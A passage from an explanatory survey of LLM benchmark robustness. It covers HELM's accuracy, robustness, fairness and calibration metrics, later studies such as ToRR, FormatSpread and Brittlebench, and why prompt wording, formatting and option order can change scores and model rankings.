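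Combining metrics revealed a disparity that neither accuracy nor robustness showed alone. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, had almost the same accuracy on comments that mentioned Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%), near chance for a yes/no task. Under the robustness perturbations, accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and 24.3% on those that mentioned White people. A moderation system built on such a model would be unreliable for both groups, but a typo would change its classification more often on comments about Black people.

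### What the 2022 results showed

Liang and colleagues found very strong correlations among accuracy, robustness and fairness across all scenarios. The most accurate model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, also ranked first in robustness and fairness. On question answering, robustness and fairness perturbations typically lowered a model's score by 5 to 10 points.

Some models lost far more. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under the robustness perturbations. The table lists other cases from the paper, with the share of its original score that each model kept.

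| Model | Scenario | Perturbation | Accuracy | Worst case | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2 | NarrativeQA | robustness | 72.6% | 38.9% | 54% |
| TNLG v2 | CivilComments | robustness | 60.1% | 40.9% | 68% |
| text-davinci-002 | CivilComments | fairness | 66.8% | 46.3% | 69% |
| Cohere xlarge | HellaSwag | fairness | 81.1% | 66% | 81% |
| text-davinci-002 | HellaSwag | fairness | 81.5% | 70.3% | 86% |
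| GPT-NeoX | IMDB | robustness | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96% |

The paper highlights several of these cases because they are unusual, so they do not represent a typical loss, but they show that rankings can change. GPT-NeoX was the second most accurate model on IMDB but fell out of the top ten on robust accuracy, although it lost only 3.6 points. Many models scored around 95%, so this small loss put it below most of them. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Cohere's model was 1.2 points ahead of TNLG v2 before the fairness perturbations and about two points behind afterwards.

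Calibration was less consistently related to accuracy. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science and common sense, more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. The two most accurate models, both right about 81% of the time, had calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341. But for a given model, the layouts of HellaSwag's answer options that raised accuracy also lowered calibration error. A buyer who needs reliable confidence values therefore has to measure calibration for their own task and prompt.

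### How much the correlation proves

The correlation between accuracy and robustness follows partly from how the two are defined, so it does not by itself show that accurate models are robust. If the original item counts as one of its own variants, the lowest score across the variants cannot exceed the score on the original. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy, and a model with low accuracy must also have low robust accuracy. Even if the original is left out, mild perturbations leave most answers unchanged, so the two figures stay close.

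For items marked right or wrong, robust accuracy is accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that survive every perturbation. That share is the part that describes robustness. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Q | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| R | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| S | 90% | 70% | 63% |

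The correlation between accuracy and robust accuracy is 0.98. It is this high because accuracy varies by 60 points across the models, while the share of right answers a model keeps when the inputs are perturbed varies by only 10. That share has a correlation of −0.45 with accuracy, and the most accurate model loses a larger share of its right answers than the least accurate one.

HELM's models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters and differed widely in accuracy, so a high correlation was likely whether or not the better models were steadier. Liang and colleagues themselves attribute the finding partly to how they measured robustness and fairness. Correlating accuracy with the share of answers that survive would have been a better test. (Newer studies, discussed later, ask more directly whether robustness improves with performance.)

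### What HELM left out

HELM's robustness score covers small changes to existing items, which Liang and colleagues call local robustness. They left out distribution shift partly because testing for it requires datasets that label the domain or population each item comes from, such as the hospital that produced a medical record, and few datasets do. It also requires knowing what a model was trained on, which most developers did not disclose. Film reviews, for example, are a shift for a model trained only on news, but not for one trained on millions of reviews.

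Adversarial search would have required too many queries for HELM. In such a search, an evaluator tries a change to the input and uses the model's reply to choose the next one, until the model fails or the budget runs out. At 100 attempts per item, testing 30 models on 1,000 items would take up to three million queries for one scenario, more than a sixth of the queries in the entire HELM evaluation. The team also judged that red teaming, in which people write attacks by hand, could not cover so many models and scenarios.

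A high robustness score in HELM means a model handles common writing mistakes in familiar questions. It is weak evidence that the model will do well on questions from a new source, and even weaker evidence that it will hold up against a user who searches for wordings that make it fail.

### One prompt for thirty models

HELM gave all models the same prompts so that differences in score would come from the models. In a separate analysis, it varied the prompts for some models and found that the choice of prompt could determine which model scored higher.

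Changing the solved examples usually had little effect. For 24 of 28 models, the median difference between the best and worst of three sets of examples was below three points. The exception was the version of NaturalQuestions (questions from Google searches) that includes a relevant passage in the prompt, where the median difference was 17.3 points. On that version, the OpenAI model davinci scored 37.6%, 61.1% and 63.6% with the three sets. Including one example instead of none clearly helped on every task except one of the summarisation datasets, but adding more brought no consistent benefit.

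Changing the instruction and the labels around the item affected models differently. With one variant, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions, while BLOOM fell from about 60% to 8.5%. GLM did best on all four scenarios tested when the prompt began by presenting the assistant as an expert.

The largest swings in accuracy came from the layout of multiple-choice items. HELM compared three methods. The joint method lists all the options with letters, as MMLU does. The separate method scores each option separately as a continuation of the question, like the cloze layout described earlier. The adjusted method does the same but corrects for how probable the option's text is without the question. On HellaSwag, OPT scored 79.1% with the separate method, 54.8% with the adjusted method and 30.2% with the joint method, which is close to guessing. Liang and colleagues warn of such swings,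 noting that accuracy can move from 30% to 80% for the same model and scenario. Part of the gap between the joint and separate scores may come from the solved examples, since the joint prompt contained five and the separate prompt contained none.

On OpenBookQA, the method changed the comparison between models:

| Method | OPT | Anthropic's model | OPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% | +2.8 |
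| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | +0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% | −38.7 |
| Best for each | 58.6% | 69.6% | −11.0 |

The models are nearly equal under two methods and almost 39 points apart under the third. All three methods are standardised, but the choice between them changes what one would report about the two models. The last row is probably the fairest comparison of how much science the models know, because it doesn't penalise OPT for its trouble with lettered options. The joint row is the relevant one for someone who wants to set lettered exam questions.

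Liang and colleagues justify their generic prompts by treating a prompt as something a user types. On this view, a model should cope with ordinary prompts, and evaluators shouldn't search for the wording that suits it best. This approach is reasonable for a public product, but it disadvantages some models. T0++, for example, was designed to work without solved examples, but HELM gave it five. The team concede that their findings raise "fundamental questions" about whether a uniform prompt is fair, and they suggest that developers state how others should test their models.

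These results also show a limit of the robustness metric. It measures the effect of a typo in an item under one template, but a change of template could lower the same model's score by 30 or 40 points. HELM reported the effect of template changes in an additional analysis of a few models, so the main results don't show it.

### What survived in later leaderboards

A year later, CRFM released a smaller successor, *HELM Lite*. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) describe the original as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They dropped the perturbations for robustness and fairness because both metrics correlated well with accuracy, and they dropped calibration because outsiders could no longer access the probabilities of many newer models. They also reduced the three sets of solved examples to one and limited HELM Lite to capabilities, leaving safety to a separate benchmark.

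Calibration was dropped because measuring it without the model's probabilities would cost much more. An evaluator would have to estimate confidence another way, for example by asking each question many times and counting how often the model repeats its answer.

The case for dropping robustness and fairness is weaker. Their strong correlation with accuracy means that accuracy roughly predicts a model's rank among many models of very different quality. But a buyer usually chooses between a few good models, and a small loss can reverse their order, as it did for GPT-NeoX. A strong correlation also doesn't rule out a collapse like TNLG v2's on NarrativeQA, a scenario that HELM Lite kept. The announcement limits the argument to the metrics it calls "the simple ones we defined in HELM Classic", which allows for better ones, but HELM Lite did not introduce any.

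Using a single set of examples has a similar drawback. Liang and colleagues accept that individual results will vary more and hope that the aggregate will remain stable. But HELM Lite also kept NaturalQuestions with passages, on which the choice of examples had changed the median model's score by 17.3 points. Newer models may be less sensitive to that choice, but a test with one set of examples cannot show whether they are.

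HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over scenarios. This avoids averaging scores on different scales, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30, and adding a model can change the others' win rates. The scoring also penalises correct answers in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which the team attribute to the newer model following instructions less well.

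Later leaderboards continued to concentrate on capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) introduced scenarios for measuring general capabilities, alongside specialised leaderboards for areas such as safety, instruction following and languages other than English. Using separate leaderboards gives up one of HELM's original principles. In 2022, Liang and colleagues argued for measuring every property on the same scenarios so that trade-offs would be visible. If a model's safety and accuracy are measured on different prompts, the two scores don't show whether it is safe on the tasks where it is accurate.

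Stanford CRFM released *HELM Arabic* in December 2025. It reports the mean score across seven Arabic benchmarks, one of them on safety. The prompts contained no solved examples and labelled the options with Arabic letters, and each subset was limited to 1,000 randomly chosen items. The published method includes no perturbations and no fairness or calibration metric.

The HELM software has kept more metrics beyond accuracy than the leaderboards have. Its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples. Every leaderboard lets readers inspect the prompts and replies behind a score, so they can see which template produced it. But according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding features and leaderboard results on 1 June 2026, and volunteers now maintain the code. Anyone who wants a HELM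 score for a newer model will have to run the tests themselves, and some tests may stop working as developers withdraw models or change their APIs.

### ToRR: robustness built into the score

Some of HELM's creators returned to robustness in a narrower benchmark, ToRR. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models reason about tables, for example when they find a figure in a financial report or check a claim against a Wikipedia table. The benchmark consists of ten existing datasets, and the team drew 100 items each from most of them.

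Each item appears in 35 versions. The team wrote every table in seven text formats, including JSON and HTML, and used each format with the original table and with four rearrangements of it, such as shuffled rows or swapped rows and columns. The instruction and solved examples stayed the same, and the models always output their most likely token, which removes most of the chance variation between runs. A few rearrangements may have accidentally changed the right answer, but the team's checks suggest this is rare.

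ToRR reports two numbers for each model. Performance is the average score over all items and versions. Robustness is

*R* = 1 − average over items of (best score − worst score)

where the best and worst scores are those the model achieved on the same item across the 35 versions. Applied to the four-item grid in the opening section, the formula gives a range of 0 for items A and B and 1 for items C and D, so *R* is 0.5, while worst-case accuracy is 0.25. The difference is item B, which the model always got wrong. Under HELM's measure it counts as a failure, and under ToRR's it counts as stable.

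A model that failed every version of every item would have perfect robustness in ToRR, so *R* is useful only beside the performance score. However, a model with low performance can still have a high *R*, so *R* avoids the built-in link between accuracy and robustness that makes HELM's correlation less informative. Adding versions can widen the range for an item but never narrow it, so a value of *R* based on 35 versions is not comparable with one based on five.

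The team tested 14 models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. These are some of their results:

| Model | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, and it hardly changes without the three weakest. The correlation isn't built into the formulas, so it is better evidence than HELM's that stronger models are more robust, at least when the format of a table changes. However, Llama 3.1 405B was less robust than Qwen2 72B despite performing slightly better, and Mistral 7B was more robust than the larger Mixtral.

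Even the steadiest model had an average range of 0.30 per item. Yet no format was best overall, and changing the format moved any one model's average score by at most 0.06, because a format that helped with one table hurt with another and the effects mostly cancelled out. An evaluator who compared only average scores per format would have concluded that format barely mattered.

The effects did not cancel out enough to keep the rankings stable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeatedly ranked the models with randomly chosen versions and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was generally low with one version per ranking, and using ten raised it by more than 0.35 on average. On FinQA, which contains financial questions, agreement rose from 0.35 with one version to 0.93 with eleven, but on NumericNLG,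 where models write descriptions of scientific tables, it rose from 0.29 to only 0.54. These gains are slightly overstated, because two random sets of eleven versions out of 35 have three or four in common on average.

Extra versions also made up for having fewer items. Rankings based on 50 items in two versions were about as reliable as rankings based on 100 items in one. Both designs require 100 answers from each model, but the first needs only half as many questions with verified answers and also lets the evaluator measure robustness.

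## How far can wording and formatting alone move a score?

In HELM, one model's accuracy on the same questions fell from 79.1% to 30.2% when the harness listed the options with letters instead of scoring each one separately. That switch changed the information in the prompt as well as its format. Other researchers have made much smaller changes, such as removing a colon, swapping two options or replacing a word with a synonym.

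### Equivalent layouts

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested prompt layouts that differ only in punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates these layouts from a grammar, a set of rules for building prompt templates. The basic part of a template is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the item's text. Other rules join fields with a space, a line break or another divider, and number lists with letters or Roman numerals. A descriptor's capitalization can change but its wording can't. Two layouts are equivalent if they combine the same descriptors by the same rules, so a person would read them as the same prompt.

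The team applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, all of them multiple-choice or classification tasks, and kept the instructions and solved examples fixed. Even with only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. In some cases a single change made a large difference:

| Change to the layout | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" lose their colons | 4.3% | 82.6% |
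| "Passage::" and "Answer::" gain a space after the colons | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Sentences numbered [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" written in small letters | 61.4% | 71.4% |

In the first case, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. The harness took the label to which the model gave the highest probability as the answer, so random picking would have scored about 25%. A score of 4.3% is too low for guessing, so with the colons in place the model must have favoured labels that were almost always wrong.

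Finding the best and worst layouts is expensive. With 320 layouts and 1,000 items, a full test takes 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread reduces the cost by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines without wasting money on the others. Each layout is a machine, and each pull tests it on a small batch of items. For every layout the tool keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy,

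Beta(*α* + successes, *β* + failures)

where *α* and *β* encode a guess made before any testing. In each round it draws one random value from every layout's distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. A layout with few tests has a wide distribution and still gets a high draw now and then, while a layout with many failures rarely does. Half the budget goes to finding the best layout. The other half goes to finding the worst, by testing the layout with the lowest draw.

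With 51,200 answers, about 16% of the number needed for a full evaluation, this search found a spread within one point of the true one. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the layouts gave estimates that were off by up to four points. A search that improved one layout step by step would probably do badly, because a small change that helps does not indicate what to try next. When Sclar and colleagues changed a layout twice in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

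The paper's headline figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The search over 320 layouts found a larger spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B, run in compressed form with one solved example. But these are the most extreme results among 53 tasks. The median spread in that search was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. As with ToRR's ranges, testing more versions widens the spread. Going from ten layouts to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

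A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a second layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Ordinary error bars account for the choice of items but not the choice of layout, so two teams could have published opposite conclusions about the same models, each supported by a significance test.

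### Answer order and labels

Evaluators can also change the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and the symbols that label them. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, changed both on MMLU and compared the rankings of 11 models.

An option such as "both A and B" stops making sense when the other options are shuffled, so the team edited three subjects by hand and shuffled only those. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 6.0 points and rose to fifth. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so chance explains some of these changes. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that all the models they tested lost accuracy when the option texts were shuffled, though some lost more than others.

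In another test, Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position in every MMLU question. The table shows scores for four of the models.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 35.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 52.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
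| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

Llama 2 7B ranked last of the 11 models with the original option order and first when every correct answer was A. That is a move of ten places, more than the eight mentioned in the paper's abstract. The first-place rank is not evidence of knowledge, since a program that always printed "A" would have scored 100%. The test measures how strongly a model is biased toward a position or letter. Llama 2 7B is biased toward A and Llama 2 13B toward C, so any particular order of options helps some models and hurts others. Yi-34B has a milder bias, and its score moves less.

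Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the new one was 0.46 with the answer at A and 0.86 with the answer at D. (The paper defines its agreement measure as (τ + 1)/2, but recalculating from the published scores shows that these values are ordinary tau.) Replacing the letters with symbols such as "$" and "&" also reordered the models. Removing the subject's name from the instruction or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" hardly affected the ranking, with agreement above 0.9. Rankings changed when an edit interacted with a preference that differed between models.

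### Brittlebench

Both of these studies tested models that are now several generations old. Brittlebench, the project from Meta whose definition of a meaning-preserving perturbation appeared in the opening section, includes newer ones. The figures here come from its revision of 23 October 2026, which differ from those in the February version. Romanou and colleagues use 15 perturbations in four groups:

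| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos; dropped function words such as "of"; spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces; merged words; split words |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | a persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | different words; different sentence structure; free rewording |

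Some of the word-level changes are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo and a 30% chance of being a candidate for splitting or merging. Each character has a 10% chance of being followed by a run of up to ten spaces, which can break up words. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

The team applied the perturbations to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, which consists of short Python programming tasks, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families.

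#### Did the meaning survive?

A typo can make a question unanswerable, in which case a lower score is not evidence of brittleness. GPT-5 checked for this by comparing 2,400 original items with their perturbed versions, 100 for each pairing of the six multiple-choice benchmarks with the four riskiest perturbations: typos, dropped words, merged words and split words. It judged that crucial information was preserved in 99.8% of cases and changed or lost in five. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as a "greater than" that had been split.

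Three human experts also labelled 35 items for each pairing. They agreed with one another in 89% of cases and with GPT-5 in 94%. GPT-5 almost never found a problem, so if it and the experts answered the same yes-or-no question, most of the remaining 6% must be items that the experts considered altered and GPT-5 didn't. If 6% of items really did become unanswerable, a model that normally scores 78% would lose about three points by guessing among four options on those items. That is less than the largest drops under these perturbations, but not negligible.

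#### How much accuracy the models lost

For each group of perturbations, Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop, which is the original score minus the score under the most damaging perturbation in the group. The table gives these drops in points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
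|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

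Word-level changes lowered every model's score, with worst-case losses of 6 to 10 points. The typical loss was smaller. Averaged over all six word-level perturbations, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by only 0.19 points, while runs of spaces lowered it by 6.49, its largest loss.

The difference between Claude and GPT-5 may not hold on other benchmarks. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

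GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it answered with little preparation. Its original score was lower than that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, so this setting clearly didn't show GPT-5 at its best. Romanou and colleagues chose it because many evaluators use it to save money, and they treat the results as a lower bound on GPT-5's performance. GPT-5's scores may drop less when it reasons at length.

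Padding affected the models much more unevenly than typos did. Adding five quotation marks to each end of a question would not make it harder for any user to understand, but it lowered Claude's score by 1.87 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.61. With solved examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 76.72% to 49.38%.

Paraphrases had a mild effect on every model except GPT-5, and they raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about two to three points. This could mean that models handle different wordings well. Alternatively, as Romanou and colleagues suggest, a language model's paraphrases may be easier to process because they replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing. If so, paraphrases written by people would be a harder test.

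#### Code and combined perturbations

Word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83% on HumanEval, but by only 3.2 points on GSM8K. The gap arose because the model copied the split words into its programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python can't run even though the logic is right. The meaning check didn't cover HumanEval, and a space inside a variable name matters more in code than in prose. The HumanEval drop is therefore better evidence that models copy errors from the prompt than that they fail to understand it.

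Real messages often contain several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, far more than any single perturbation did. The order also mattered, because the second change acts on text the first has already altered. The two changes rarely cancelled each other out. A benchmark that tests one change at a time may understate how much accuracy falls on messy input, although this evidence comes from one small model on one benchmark.

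### Splitting the variance

Since gains and losses cancel out in an average score, Brittlebench also looks at each item separately.

Let *yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly under prompt *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let *pᵢ* be the average of row *i*, which is the share of prompts under which the model gets that item right, and let *p* be the average of the whole grid. The distance of any cell from the overall average has two parts:

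*yᵢⱼ* − *p* = (*pᵢ* − *p*) + (*yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all cells gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the squares of the two parts remain. Their cross-product disappears, because within each row the differences *yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ* add up to zero. So

total variance = average of (*pᵢ* − *p*)² + average of (*yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)²

The first term, the item part, is large when the model always passes some items and always fails others. The second, the prompt part, is large when the model gets the same item right under some prompts and wrong under others. Since every cell is 0 or 1, the total equals *p*(1 − *p*) and the prompt part equals the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

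In the four-by-four grid from the opening section, the row averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and the overall average is 0.5625. The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The prompt part is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.1875)/4 = 0.109, which leaves 0.137 for the items. Prompts therefore account for 44% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. To calculate it for a model, they add up the prompt parts over all benchmarks and divide by the sum of the total variances.

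The prompt accounted for around half of the variance in scores for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompt, while on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks most of it came from the items. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models already know most of what MMLU and GPQA test, so they differ mainly in how they react to surface changes. This explanation is less convincing for GPQA, which is hard. A model that is unsure of an answer can easily switch to another option when the prompt changes, so frequent guessing would also make the prompt's share of the variance large.

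A model can have a high brittleness score even if its benchmark score barely moves. If a model fails a different tenth of the items under each of ten prompts, it scores 90% every time, so the spread is zero. But every row average is also 0.9, so the item part is zero and the brittleness score is 100%. In the four-by-four grid, only 0.012 of the prompt part comes from some prompts being better overall. The other 0.098 comes from prompts that help on one item and hurt on another. The result on a single question can therefore be much less reliable than the benchmark average suggests, as ToRR found with table formats.

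Because Brittlebench ran each prompt only once, the prompt part of the variance also includes chance, so it is an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. In the extreme case, if a model had a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever the wording, nearly all its variance would appear to come from the prompts. With repeated runs, an evaluator could calculate the variance between answers to the same prompt and subtract it. Romanou and colleagues assume that this variance is small because they chose settings that make output nearly deterministic, such as a temperature of zero for Claude.

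The brittleness score also depends on the perturbations, since a harsher set would raise it for every model. The score is useful for comparing models within Brittlebench, but it isn't a fixed property of a model. Because the grid records only whether each answer is right or wrong, a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score.

### Synonyms, grammar and paraphrase

Brittlebench found that paraphrases did little harm to most models' scores. Two other studies found larger losses from rewording, partly because they produced the new wordings differently.

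Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, varied vocabulary and grammar separately. For the lexical version of each item, a Llama model replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser (a program that identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence) found possible rearrangements, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and the Llama model applied one without changing the vocabulary. The team tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (free-text answers about clinical cases, scored out of 50 against medical guidelines).

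| Benchmark | Average loss, new words | Average loss, new grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap, F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language. The MMLU result supports this only if the synonyms kept the meaning, and the paper's own example casts doubt on that. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the lexical version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A psychology student who knew the standard term might hesitate too. The prompt asked the Llama model to preserve specialist terms, but the model did not do so here. MMLU is full of such terms, and the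 lexical rewrite changed the options as well as the question, so some of the 7.72 points probably come from the questions becoming harder.

The SQuAD figures are a fairer comparison because the rewriting didn't change the answer in the passage. On SQuAD, changing the words lowered scores only slightly more than changing the grammar did. The evidence that vocabulary matters much more than grammar therefore comes mainly from the benchmark where synonyms are most likely to do damage.

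Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions but not the answer options. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They then tested 34 models, from small ones that did no better than chance to Mistral Large, and took the most probable token as the answer.

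Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the originals and 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. That suggests a loss of four or five points, although the original and paraphrase averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

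Individual answers changed more often than the average score suggests. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the six versions of a question in about 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also warns that aggregate accuracy can hide such instability. It recommends reporting worst-case accuracy and the share of questions solved under at least one paraphrase, in addition to the average.

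### Why the studies disagree about rankings

A company comparing models may not mind if all the scores fall, as long as the best model still ranks first. Findings on whether rankings change seem to conflict. Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the order of their six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed largely the same on all six benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues found stable rankings on MMLU and less stable ones on SQuAD and AMEGA.

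| Study | Models ranked | Original scores | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | 43% to 82% | Spearman 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Kostić and colleagues, MMLU | 23 | 13% to 86% | Kendall 0.98 (words), 0.99 (grammar) |
| Kostić and colleagues, SQuAD | 23 | 36% to 94% (F1) | Kendall 0.93 (words), 0.87 (grammar) |
| Kostić and colleagues, AMEGA | 23 | 16 to 40 out of 50 | Kendall 0.89 (words), 0.87 (grammar) |
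| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | 24% to 87% | Kendall above 0.9 |

Spearman's coefficient can take the same values as Kendall's but is based on how many places each model moves in the ranking. The range for Romanou and colleagues covers the individual perturbations, without solved examples.

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks when two models change places. Suppose one model leads another by *g* points, and a perturbation costs the leader *d*₁ points and its rival *d*₂. They change places only if

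*d*₁ − *d*₂ > *g*

If a change in wording or formatting lowers two models' scores equally, their order stays the same, however large the drop. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered GPT-OSS-120B's MMLU score from 86.1% to 76.4% and a large Qwen3 model's from 85.5% to 76.1%. Both lost more than nine points, and their order didn't change. In Brittlebench, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, but Qwen3 4B's only from 75.7% to 68.5%. The smaller model went from 2.8 points behind to 6.5 points ahead.

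Rankings therefore depend on the type of perturbation, because some types affect models more unevenly than others. In Brittlebench, padding with line breaks or quotation marks disturbed the rankings most, with average Spearman coefficients of 0.63 and 0.67, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Option order had a similarly uneven effect in the older study by Alzahrani and colleagues. Rewording a whole question seems to lower most competent models' scores by about the same amount. Lunardi and colleagues also mixed the versions, choosing one at random for each question (sometimes the original), and ranked the models by their median score over 1,000 such mixtures. A wording that happened to suit one model on one question would have had little influence on the result.

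The gaps between the models' scores matter just as much. Lunardi and colleagues ranked models with average scores from 24% to 87%, and no paraphrase will put a model that guesses ahead of one that gets most questions right. Pairs that far apart keep the rank correlation, Kendall's tau, high. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so tau would still be 0.96 if paraphrasing completely reversed the order of the top five and changed nothing else. Those five models, which are the ones a buyer would consider, have averages between 83% and 87%. On AMEGA, by contrast, 18 of the 23 models scored between 30 and 40 out of 50, so small losses that varied by model were enough to reorder them.

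Kostić and colleagues attribute the less stable rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA to the complexity of those tasks, but the smaller number of items could also explain them. If a rewording changes whether a model is right on 10% of the items, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change in its score has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*n*) for *n* items. That is about 0.25 percentage points for the 15,858 MMLU questions in the study and 1 point for the 1,000 SQuAD questions, and AMEGA has only 135 questions. Rankings on the smaller benchmarks would therefore move more even if the tasks were no more complex. To test this, one could draw 1,000 MMLU questions at random and check whether the ranking is still as stable.

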